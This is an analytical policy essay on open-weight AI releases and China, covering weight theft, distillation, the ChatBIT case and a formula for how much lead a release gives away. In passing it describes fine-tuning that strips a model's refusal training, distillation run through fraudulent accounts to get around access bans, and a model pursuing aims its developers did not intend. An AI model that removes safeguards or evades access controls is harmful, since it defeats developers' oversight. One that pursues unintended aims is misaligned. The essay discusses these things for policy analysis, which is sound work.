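# Chinese state theft and the release of open-weight AI models

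## Open weights and the four ways a model's abilities can reach China

Developers of large AI models decide, for each model, whether to let the public download it or to keep it on their own computers and sell access. Since 2023 American politicians, researchers and companies have argued about what that decision means for China. Some say that when an American company publishes a powerful model, it gives China abilities that China would otherwise have to steal or build. Others reply that China would get those abilities anyway, and that holding American models back mostly helps the companies that sell closed ones. Since 2025 the argument has increasingly been about whether the United States should restrict the models that Chinese companies publish. People often treat the two questions as one, though someone can easily answer them differently.

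### What publishing the weights changes

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They determine the model's output for a given input, according to a study of open models by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. RAND, a policy research institute, reported in 2024 that the weights of frontier models, the most capable at a given time, take up terabytes of storage.

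An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else sends questions to a service and gets answers back. Journalists often call open-weight models "open source", which slightly overstates how open they are. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a guide that the Chinese developer Z.ai co-wrote, notes that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. A downloader can use and alter the finished model but could not repeat the work that produced it.

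Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own or rented machines without the developer seeing what they do. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples, such as medical text for a hospital or military text for an army. NTIA notes that fine-tuning usually takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch.

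Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several such results, including one in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with under $200 of computing power. Llama 2 is an old model, and the price is probably much higher at the frontier. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise just to run and fine-tune. Researchers have also removed the safeguards from a closed model through its developer's paid fine-tuning service, but the developer of a closed model can shut the account or change the service.

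A developer can release a closed model later, but it cannot take a release back. It can delete the files from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but people who already have copies can pass them on. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. NTIA notes that very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal takedown requests are more likely to work, but an American request would presumably have little effect in a Chinese data centre.

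### Four routes

An American model's abilities can reach China through publication of its weights, theft of its weights, distillation (training another model on its answers), or independent development. These routes differ in what the recipient gets and what it must already have.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What it must already have | Do closed weights block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The model itself | Chips to run it, engineers to adapt it | Yes |
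| Weight theft | The model itself | Chips, engineers, and a way into the developer's systems | No, only good security does |
| Distillation | Answers that can teach some of the model's skills to another model | A model to train, chips, engineers, and access to the service | No, but they make it less effective |
| Independent building | A comparable model of its own | Many chips, data, engineers and training methods | No |

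Publication is the cheapest route for the recipient, because someone else has paid for the training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both closed models. It estimated that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The recipient still needs computing power, which depends mainly on advanced chips. A laboratory with few chips can run a downloaded model for a small staff but may be unable to serve it to millions of people.

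Weight theft means copying a closed model's weights without permission, by intrusion or through an insider. According to RAND, the thief then needs only enough compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which is how the weights fit together. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to work it out from them. Keeping the weights closed does not prevent theft and, if anything, creates the motive for it, since nobody needs to steal a model that is free to download. RAND accordingly sees no value in guarding copies of a published model. How well closing a model keeps its abilities from China therefore depends on how good its developer's security is.

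Distillation needs no access to the weights. The distiller sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to answer the same way. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review published by AsiaOne and based on more than 300 Chinese documents, includes a November 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic sells access to Claude and campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it has an interest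 in how people read those figures.

Distilling a model yields less than stealing it. The Reuters review found that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing. Anthropic agrees on the second point, saying that extraction at scale requires advanced chips. Keeping the weights closed doesn't prevent distillation, because the developer makes money by letting customers query the model, but it does make distillation less effective. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that in the technique's original form, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to every possible output. Anyone with the weights can compute those probabilities, but a customer of a closed service normally sees only the finished answer, and Sokhansanj knows of no evidence that distillers have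 obtained more. The developer can also ban suspicious accounts, though this may have limited effect. Anthropic describes a single reseller network that ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

The last way is independent building, where a Chinese laboratory trains its own model to the same level. The laboratory needs everything the American developer needed, and the American decision whether to publish doesn't directly affect this route. The United States counters it with export controls, legal rules that require government permission before certain goods, software or technology go abroad, in this case advanced chips. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent.

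In practice, laboratories combine these routes. A laboratory can start from a downloaded model, add distilled examples, and do a great deal of original engineering, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell how much each contributed. The argument against American releases depends partly on the speed of the other routes, because publishing a model helps China only to the extent that they are slower. If a Chinese laboratory would have built an equal model three months later, publishing the American one gave China those abilities three months sooner.

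### Which of these is theft?

A Chinese laboratory that downloads a model Meta has published, fine-tunes it and uses it has not stolen it, because Meta gave the copy away. Any objection to the result is an objection to Meta's decision to publish the model. The laboratory might break the licence, since some licences restrict use or redistribution, but NTIA notes that such terms can be hard to enforce.

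If a spy inside an American company copies the weights of a closed model and sends them to Beijing, that is theft in the ordinary sense and very likely in the legal one. The Economic Espionage Act makes the theft of trade secrets a crime, and Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, argues that frontier weights comfortably meet the American definition of a trade secret. Under that definition, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect.

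The hard case is a Chinese company that buys a model's answers through a service and trains its own model on them. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors, so the company has probably broken a contract. Sokhansanj doubts that it has stolen anything. Copyright doesn't protect text without a human author, and trade-secret law applies poorly to answers that anyone with an account can get.

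Tishler thinks a court could well disagree, citing *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 appeal in which the defendants had used a bot to take more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Each quote was public, but the judges held that collecting them at a scale no human could manage might still be improper. Sokhansanj reads the ruling as the outer limit of the theory, because it concerned a proprietary database and allegedly copied code. This narrower reading seems better, because the scraped quotes reproduced part of Compulife's database, whereas a model's answers reproduce no part of its weights. Still, Tishler found no published decision directly on distillation, so the question is open.

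The company's legal position is worse if it used false identities, which it more or less has to do to use Claude, because Anthropic does not sell commercial access in China. Sokhansanj thinks that using fake accounts to get around a ban could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. On that view, the offence is the way the company gained access. American companies also train on rivals' answers. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

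The Trump administration makes a similar distinction in stronger language. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, has defended legitimate distillation but described the large-scale, covert kind as aimed at stealing American technology, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Chinese officials call distillation a standard technique. It seems clearest to use "theft" only for copied weights and "distillation" for distillation, adding "through fraudulent accounts" where that is the accusation.

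### The companies

Eight companies come up repeatedly, and all have money at stake. Among the American ones, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* places OpenAI and Anthropic on the side of closed frontier models and Meta and Nvidia on the side of open ones.

- Meta, the owner of Facebook, developed the Llama models and published their weights.
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps its most powerful models closed but has also published some smaller ones.
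- Anthropic makes the closed Claude models and supports export controls on chips.
- Nvidia designs the chips that most developers want, so it gains when more people run models of their own.
- DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose R1 model brought Chinese open weights to wide attention.
- Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, publishes the Qwen models.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, publishes the Kimi models.
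- Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University and publishes the GLM models.

### How the worry moved from American releases to Chinese ones

In 2023 and 2024, the debate over open weights was about American models. That changed as Chinese developers began to publish strong models while OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best ones closed. By August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

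- March 2023: Meta's LLaMA model leaks online, an early demonstration that nobody can recall weights once they are out.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order that requires a study of models with widely available weights.
- 2024: NTIA delivers the study. It concludes that the evidence does not yet justify restricting open weights and recommends that the government build the capacity to monitor them.
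- January 2025: DeepSeek publishes R1. In the same month the Commerce Department puts Zhipu on its Entity List, the list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, for helping to modernise China's military.
- August 2025: OpenAI publishes its gpt-oss models. The company's own tests had put the larger one just 1.2 percentage points behind a closed OpenAI model on a measure of practical biological knowledge, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts.
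- February 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling their closed models.
- April 2026: Kratsios makes the same accusation in a White House memorandum, a day after a House committee advances a bill to allow sanctions, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports. Two House chairmen open an inquiry that also covers what CyberScoop quotes them calling the "redistribution" of stolen capabilities as open-weight models.
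- July 2026: Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, and American officials accuse it of distilling an Anthropic model. President Trump threatens to block American access to Chinese models, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Xi Jinping calls for more openness in AI, though Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the same speech asks for security and control.
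- October 2026: Moonshot announces Kimi K3.1 Pro and says that it has reduced the model's hacking ability, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. By the middle of the month the United States has put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.
- November 2026: Washington announces further limits on China's access to advanced chips. Restrictions on overseas data centres and new defences against distillation delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

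## The argument that open release hands capabilities to China

In a post on X on 2 March 2024, the investor Vinod Khosla made the best-known version of the argument against publishing American models. Elon Musk had just sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had betrayed its mission by no longer making its work open. Khosla, whose firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI, was defending the company. When another investor, Marc Andreessen, accused him of lobbying to ban open source, Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) reports that he called AI more serious for national security than the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

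Khosla kept making the case that year, but more carefully. In May he urged an audience of congressional staff to lock down the leading American models, according to a Forbes article that OODA Loop excerpts. By October he was stressing that he would stop the release of only state-of-the-art models (Albergotti, 2024, *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI’s climate impact*). In December he told Joaquin (2024), in *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen*, that the Chinese did good research and that he would prefer they did it on their own. He doesn't seem to have thought that secrecy would stop China, but he wanted the Chinese to do the work themselves, which takes time.

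Members of Congress took up the argument in November 2024, after Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the Chinese military had used one of Meta's Llama models. Michael McCaul, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, backed a bill that could have stopped American developers from publishing weights. Just Security reported that he said the bill was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands".

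Two years later it was hard to find anyone making the argument in public. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), nobody had admitted to leading the opposition to open weights. Parts of the Trump administration leaned that way on "China hawk grounds" but had not explicitly asked for a full ban. Much of what officials had considered was restricting Americans' access to Chinese models, whereas Khosla had wanted to keep American models away from China. In 2025 the Commerce Department weighed putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut Americans off from their models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

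Beijing may be starting to reason as Khosla did. In July 2026 it announced its own draft export controls, which CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, read as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights.

### Five premises

None of these people set the argument out in steps. In its strongest form it needs five premises:

1. The ability matters to state power, for example in war, espionage or surveillance.
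2. China does not have it yet.
3. The published weights would supply it in a form that China can use.
4. Withholding the weights would keep it from China for a useful length of time.
5. That delay is worth more than the benefits of publishing.

If all five conditions hold for the same model, the company should not publish it, and perhaps the government should prevent the release. An advanced model for folding laundry might meet most of them but not the one about state power. The argument therefore applies to particular models, not to open weights in general, and Khosla eventually said more or less the same.

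The fullest official account is NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which President Biden ordered. It discusses "countries of concern" in general and argues, roughly, that a developer in such a country can download an American model instead of training one and spend the savings on better products. A government that would have subsidised the training can pay for something else, such as educating engineers. Engineers also learn from the model how Americans design and train such systems, and the armed forces get a cheap model that they can run even where network connections are poor.

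NTIA lists target recognition, signal detection, combat simulation and drone swarms among the possible military uses, citing a 2021 article on military AI in general. The list is therefore better evidence of what armies want from AI than of what a downloaded language model can do for them. Still, the claim that advanced AI matters to state power is probably the least disputed of the five. People disagree more about which abilities matter, since a model that excels at customer service may be of little use to an army.

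NTIA's best point is that a country that can download a finished model does not need chips to train it. Publication therefore gets around the most demanding part of the American export controls, although the country still needs chips to run the model.

Whether China lacks the ability depends on the date. In 2024, NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, including countries of concern. Meta was then publishing models that Chinese developers could not easily match. By September 2026, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Hedlin also cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

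In 2024 the argument applied to models that American companies were releasing. In 2026 an American company would generally have to publish something close to the best closed models to give China much that was new. A smaller American model might still lead in some speciality, but that is a much weaker reason for a general rule.

Chinese organisations could mostly use openly released weights. A licence offers little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms prohibited it. Astral Codex Ten suggests that someone who holds a model's weights today can use the model but cannot improve on it as a frontier laboratory would. This limit seems to apply to hobbyists and small companies, but less to Alibaba or DeepSeek, which have the chips and engineers to train a downloaded model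 further.

The last premise compares two things that nobody has measured. NTIA's list of benefits includes wider use of American technology abroad, closer ties with allies, and safety research by people outside the big companies. The companies that signed the July 2026 open letter published by Microsoft (2026) stress competition and customers' control over their own data. A critic can also accept that denying China technology works in general but reject the approach for open-weight models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* grants that export controls can delay China, but predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push other countries towards Chinese models.

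### Marginal risk

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare publication with. NTIA assesses marginal risk, the additional risk that widely available weights introduce compared with closed models or other technologies. It counts a risk as marginal only if the risk meets three conditions.

The risk must be greater when the weights are open. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers with ties to foreign states who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and that it could not have done so if the weights had been public. But NTIA also noted that the hackers had chosen closed models, which suggests that adversaries may do so even when open ones are available. A foreign agency can already open an account and get some of the capabilities that people fear open release would provide, at least until the developer catches it.

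The risk must also be greater than that from ordinary technology, such as search engines, or from AI models too small to count as powerful. If a Chinese engineer could find the same information in a textbook, the model has added only convenience.

It must also come from future releases, beyond the weights people can already download. I suspect few supporters of the argument in 2024 expected this condition to become the hard one to meet.

 

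Strong Chinese models are already free to download, so releasing a new American model adds only the capabilities they lack. NTIA warns against taking this argument too far, since distributing an unsafe model isn't wise just because equally unsafe ones already exist.

NTIA applied this test to foreign military and intelligence research and concluded that the marginal risk was unknown. It added that this might not change, because researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence that would justify withholding a model might arrive only after its release. Someone who thinks the stakes are high enough will take this as a reason to act early, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. NTIA preferred to monitor the risk and prepare to respond.

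### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Khosla's comparison is partly right. In both cases, disclosure is permanent, and a recipient can avoid most of the enormous cost that the first developer pays. Even a temporary lead may also be valuable in a serious rivalry.

In one respect, publishing weights is worse than publishing the design of a bomb, because the weights are the finished model, while someone with a bomb design still has to obtain uranium or plutonium and build the weapon. The closest equivalent to uranium is advanced chips, which are scarce, physical, and possible to stop at a border. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2026 that selling them to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

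The comparison is limited because language models become outdated much faster than bombs. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, but a language model from 2023 is of little interest to anyone trying to reach the frontier in 2026. Keeping a model secret is therefore most useful in its first months. Khosla's restriction to state-of-the-art models fits this, but it also means his rule would cover any given model only briefly.

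Unlike the Manhattan Project, OpenAI and Anthropic have customers. They sell access to their closed models, which exposes the models to distillation. Andreessen replies that the laboratories guard their secrets much less well than the wartime programme did, but that concerns theft, which is a separate issue.

The biggest difference between releasing a bomb design and releasing an AI model is how much the public would benefit. "Nobody thinks about doing that," Khosla told Joaquin about open-sourcing the Manhattan Project, and one reason is that the public would have gained so little from it. A hospital or a small software company has no use for a bomb design but may have a lot of use for a free model. It hardly needs arguing that secrecy about the bomb was worth more than the benefits of release, but the same claim about an AI model needs an argument that the comparison doesn't provide.

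### Amodei's position in July 2026

Amodei has made the most careful recent statement from someone worried about China, and it is easy to misread. By July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the performance of American models at a much lower cost, and some American officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed the letter defending open weights. Anthropic did not, which made it the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some people accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei answered in a post on 27 July.

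In the post, which Anthropic published, he separates two fears. The main one is that authoritarian governments will build AI more powerful than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat of this kind. He writes that for this fear it is "irrelevant whether these models are released with open weights", because a laboratory might train the most dangerous model in secret and give it only to the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security.

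His secondary fear is that anyone, including criminals or terrorists, might use a powerful model for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the model itself might have serious alignment problems, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models potentially carry more of this risk than closed ones, whichever country they come from, because their developers give up control over them. He still opposes banning American businesses from using such models, since the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

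Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He proposes three other measures:

- The United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and crack down on smuggling.
- It should crack down on industrial-scale distillation.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing, ideally with China taking part.

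Fortune (2026) described Amodei as subtly undermining the industry letter while agreeing with its opposition to a ban. The signatories held that broad access to capabilities helps defenders more than attackers, but Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence would take years to deploy.

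Amodei uses "irrelevant" about the release of models that authoritarian governments build. Letting the public download a Chinese model doesn't make it more dangerous in the hands of the Chinese army. His post doesn't discuss what would happen if an American company published its best model, so it doesn't address the argument against American releases.

His other claims suggest that it would matter. He wants to stop distillation because it lets China build much better models than its chips would otherwise allow, and can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. Publishing a leading American model would give China that model's capabilities immediately, so anyone who objects to distillation for those reasons has at least as much reason to object to publication.

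Amodei's main fear, though, is of Chinese models *more powerful* than American ones, and downloading a published American model would only let China match it. To get ahead, China would have to build on the model. It could plausibly do so by using the model to speed up research or by spending the saved computing power on further training. The argument is easier to make about repression, because a government does not need the world's best model to read its citizens' messages.

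So two arguments remain, and they lead to different policies. The first concerns misuse by anyone. It does not depend on whether China already has the ability, it applies equally to Chinese and American releases, and its natural remedy is testing before release. The second is a narrower argument about China. It holds that American companies should not publish models at or near the frontier, because doing so would give up the lead that chip controls protect. Few of these companies seem inclined to publish such models. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (October 2026), the leading laboratories do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

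### How much time a release gives away

The narrow argument depends on how long China would otherwise have had to wait. Suppose a company publishes a model today. Had it kept the weights closed, China might have stolen them after *s* months, distilled an equal model after *d* months, or built one independently after *b* months. China needs only one of these routes to work, so the time given away is the shortest of the three:

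time given away = min(*s*, *d*, *b*)

If thieves would never succeed, *s* is infinite and does not affect the result. If China has already stolen the model, or has one that is equally capable, the time given away is zero.

Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so the practical question is what to expect on average. Take some invented ones. Say there is a 30% chance that China steals the weights after one month, and that otherwise it matches the model after six months by distilling or building. The expected time given away is then

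0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.5 months.

If the chance of theft is 90%, the result is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 months.

If *p* is the chance of theft, *s* the time until a theft, and *m* the time China would otherwise need to match the model, the expected time given away by open release is *m* − *p*(*m* − *s*). With these invented numbers, each additional ten percentage points of theft risk reduces that time by half a month. With perfect security, release would give away the full six months but no more, because China could still match the model by other routes. If China could match it in three months, a 30% chance of theft would reduce the expected time given away to 2.4 months.

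Averaging the time for each route separately and then picking the shortest average would be a mistake. In the first example, theft happens after one month or never, so its average time is infinite, and theft would wrongly appear to make no difference.

Estimates of *m* are rough, but they have fallen. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* records that commenters in 2024 put open models six months to a year and a half behind closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Many of the best open models were American then, so China's lag was presumably longer. The UK institute's July 2026 figure for hacking is four to seven months, and the leading open models are now Chinese. If that figure is about right, publishing the best American closed model on launch day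 would give China roughly half a year of hacking ability, and less if theft was likely anyway.

These lags include whatever Chinese laboratories gained from distillation and from earlier American releases, so they don't cleanly measure what China can do unaided. If the United States managed to stop distillation, *m* would probably grow, and publishing a frontier model would then give away more.

For some abilities *m* may already be close to zero. Anthropic gave only a few organisations access to its Mythos model because it was so good at finding software flaws. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that within weeks, two security firms got comparable results on the same code by running several older open-weight models in parallel. R Street opposes restrictions on open models, and a flaw is easier to find when one knows which code to search. Even so, withholding a model may not stop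 others from getting the same abilities elsewhere.

A company can also wait before publishing a model's weights. If China would match the model six months after its launch, publishing the weights after four months shortens the company's lead by two months, and waiting the full six doesn't shorten it at all. The Manhattan Institute proposes a similar approach, in which laboratories release capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule after independent risk evaluations. Such a delay would address much of Khosla's concern without a permanent ban.

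The formula also treats China as a single recipient. A published model reaches every Chinese company, university and military laboratory, whereas stolen weights might reach only one intelligence agency, which would have good reasons not to share them. In the example with a 90% chance of theft, that agency gains only 1.5 months on average from publication, but everyone else in China still gains six. The likelihood of theft is therefore a better reply to worries about Chinese spies than to worries about Chinese industry.

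If American companies published every frontier model at launch, China would stay level with the published frontier for as long as the practice lasted, rather than gaining 4.5 months once. It could also keep spending the money and chips it saved on other things. Withholding the models, however, could make China try harder to build its own, shortening *b*. Fortune (2026) reported in March that American controls may have had a similar effect by jump-starting China's push for technological self-reliance.

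Finally, how much a lead of a few months matters depends on what the model can do. Having a slightly better translation model for six months would do little for an army, but a six-month lead might matter a great deal if it let American companies repair their software before Chinese hackers had an equally good tool for attacking it.

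## What Chinese users have gained from open American models

The argument against American releases assumes that China can use what American companies publish. The most cited evidence is ChatBIT, a Llama-based model and the subject of a Reuters story on 1 November 2024 that alarmed Congress. Researchers with ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, built it to answer questions, and it was fairly modest.

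### ChatBIT

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented the model in a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Three of its six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body.

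Press reports disagree about which Llama model the team used. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a copy of the Reuters story, gives "Llama 2 13B", while the copy in Pakistan Today gives "Llama 13B". The researchers name LLaMA-13B, the original model of February 2023, with 13 billion weights. Llama 2 came out that July. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, also mistakenly names Llama 2, but cites the paper in which Meta introduced the original. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (Acen, 2025) still gave "Llama-2-13b" the following summer.

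Meta licensed the original LLaMA only for non-commercial research, so the team may have used a leaked copy. If so, ChatBIT is weaker evidence about the effects of deliberately releasing a model to everyone.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online. They wanted it to answer questions for open-source intelligence, meaning intelligence drawn from public material. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, told Reuters that so little data was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That comparison isn't quite fair, because training a model from scratch takes trillions of tokens and fine-tuning takes far less. The Shanghai researchers who trained a Qwen model on OpenAI's answers used about a tenth as many examples as the ChatBIT team. But Pineau is probably right that the data added little to what the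 model could do.

The team's test was also narrow. It compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned version of LLaMA, using BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on four such measures. A model fine-tuned on military dialogues will tend to pick up military phrasing, so it could gain those points without becoming more accurate. Cheung gives one example in which ChatBIT was more accurate. It correctly answered a question about the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not, though anyone could have found the answer with a search engine.

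Reuters reported that ChatBIT had beaten models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. That figure overstates the ability of Vicuna, one of those models. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) reports tests by the Chinese company Baichuan in which Vicuna-13B scored 52 on a broad English exam, compared with 84 for GPT-4, and 28 in school mathematics, compared with 90.

No public evidence shows that anyone deployed ChatBIT. The researchers didn't say whether it was in service, according to Reuters, and wrote of exploring strategic planning and command decision-making "in the future". Cheung reports that the academy's experts considered it ready for deployment in answering military questions, but this is the developers' own assessment.

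### Meta's answer

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of the company's models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which prohibited military uses and espionage. That is true, but the policy does nothing to stop an army that already has the files from using them. A Meta spokesperson added that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

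This second answer is better, but it applies only to old models. In July 2024 Meta had released Llama 3.1, which it advertised as rivalling the best closed models, and Chinese researchers could download it too.

On the Monday after the Reuters story, Meta allowed American defence and national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) listed Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among the partners. Scale AI, another partner, was adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Deccan Herald described the move as an exception to the ban on military use. Mobile World Live reported that Meta was also making its models available to agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

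The new policy gave American forces permission and technical help, but the PLA had used Llama without either. The policy also makes it harder for Meta to play down the military value of its models, because if Llama can help plan American operations, it can presumably help plan Chinese ones. Meta's best defence is the checkable claim that the PLA could have used a Chinese model instead.

### Other Chinese uses of Llama

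Other Chinese institutions tried more ambitious things than ChatBIT, at least on paper. Cheung describes three of them:

- Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second AI system made the split-second adjustments. In a simulation, the combination raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 percent.
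- Researchers at an institute of Norinco, a state arms manufacturer, explored using Llama 2-70B, a much larger model, to control simulated forces in military exercises.
- Police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, studied using such models to summarise reports and sort incidents.

All three are evidence of interest, and the first is also evidence of an experiment. Cheung's heading for the police and jamming work calls the models "deployed", but the text describes studies and a simulation. A jammer that scores well in its designers' own simulation may still be some way from working on an aircraft.

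*Artificial Eyes*, the security company Recorded Future's review of Chinese military papers, patents and purchases, concludes that the PLA and China's defence industry have "very likely" used models from Meta, OpenAI and the international BigScience project to build intelligence tools. It reaches the same conclusion about Chinese models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Tsinghua University. The company warns that people who build or sell such tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work.

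Chinese companies may have gained more than the army did. Yang and colleagues write that LLaMA "significantly benefited" research on language models and that open models sped up the field. However, Baichuan trained Baichuan 2 from scratch instead of using Meta's weights. It used 2.6 trillion tokens and a system it had built for 1,024 of Nvidia's A800 chips. Baichuan presumably gained knowledge from LLaMA and a model to compare its own against.

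DeepSeek is a more contested case. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek had "likely" used leading open-source models to create training data (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI competes with both DeepSeek and the publishers of open models, and the excerpt from its statement doesn't mention Llama or any other specific model.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025. According to Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025), she alleged that Facebook employees had briefed the Chinese government on AI, and that one could draw a "straight line" from those briefings to China's military models. The Daily Signal also reports her claim that Llama had contributed to advances such as DeepSeek.

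Meta called the testimony false. Wynn-Williams left the company in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Whistleblower Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties* (2025). Llama didn't exist until about six years later, so she can be a good witness to briefings held before she left, but not to what Chinese engineers later did with Llama's weights. Even if her account of the briefings is entirely true, a ban on publishing weights wouldn't have prevented them, because briefings are a different way of passing on knowledge.

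### Would a Chinese model have done as well?

Cheung told Reuters that these papers were the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to exploit open models, especially Meta's. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* replied that the use of Llama was no threat, because a model from early 2023 was "ancient by AI standards" and China had its own models that matched American ones.

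The Baichuan tests are useful because they compare models of ChatBIT's size that people could download in September 2023, nine months before the ChatBIT paper. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Origin | Chinese exams (C-Eval) | English exams (MMLU) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | Meta | 28.5 | 46.3 | 15.2 |
| Llama 2-13B | Meta | 35.8 | 55.1 | 15.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | Built on LLaMA | 32.8 | 52.0 | 16.5 |
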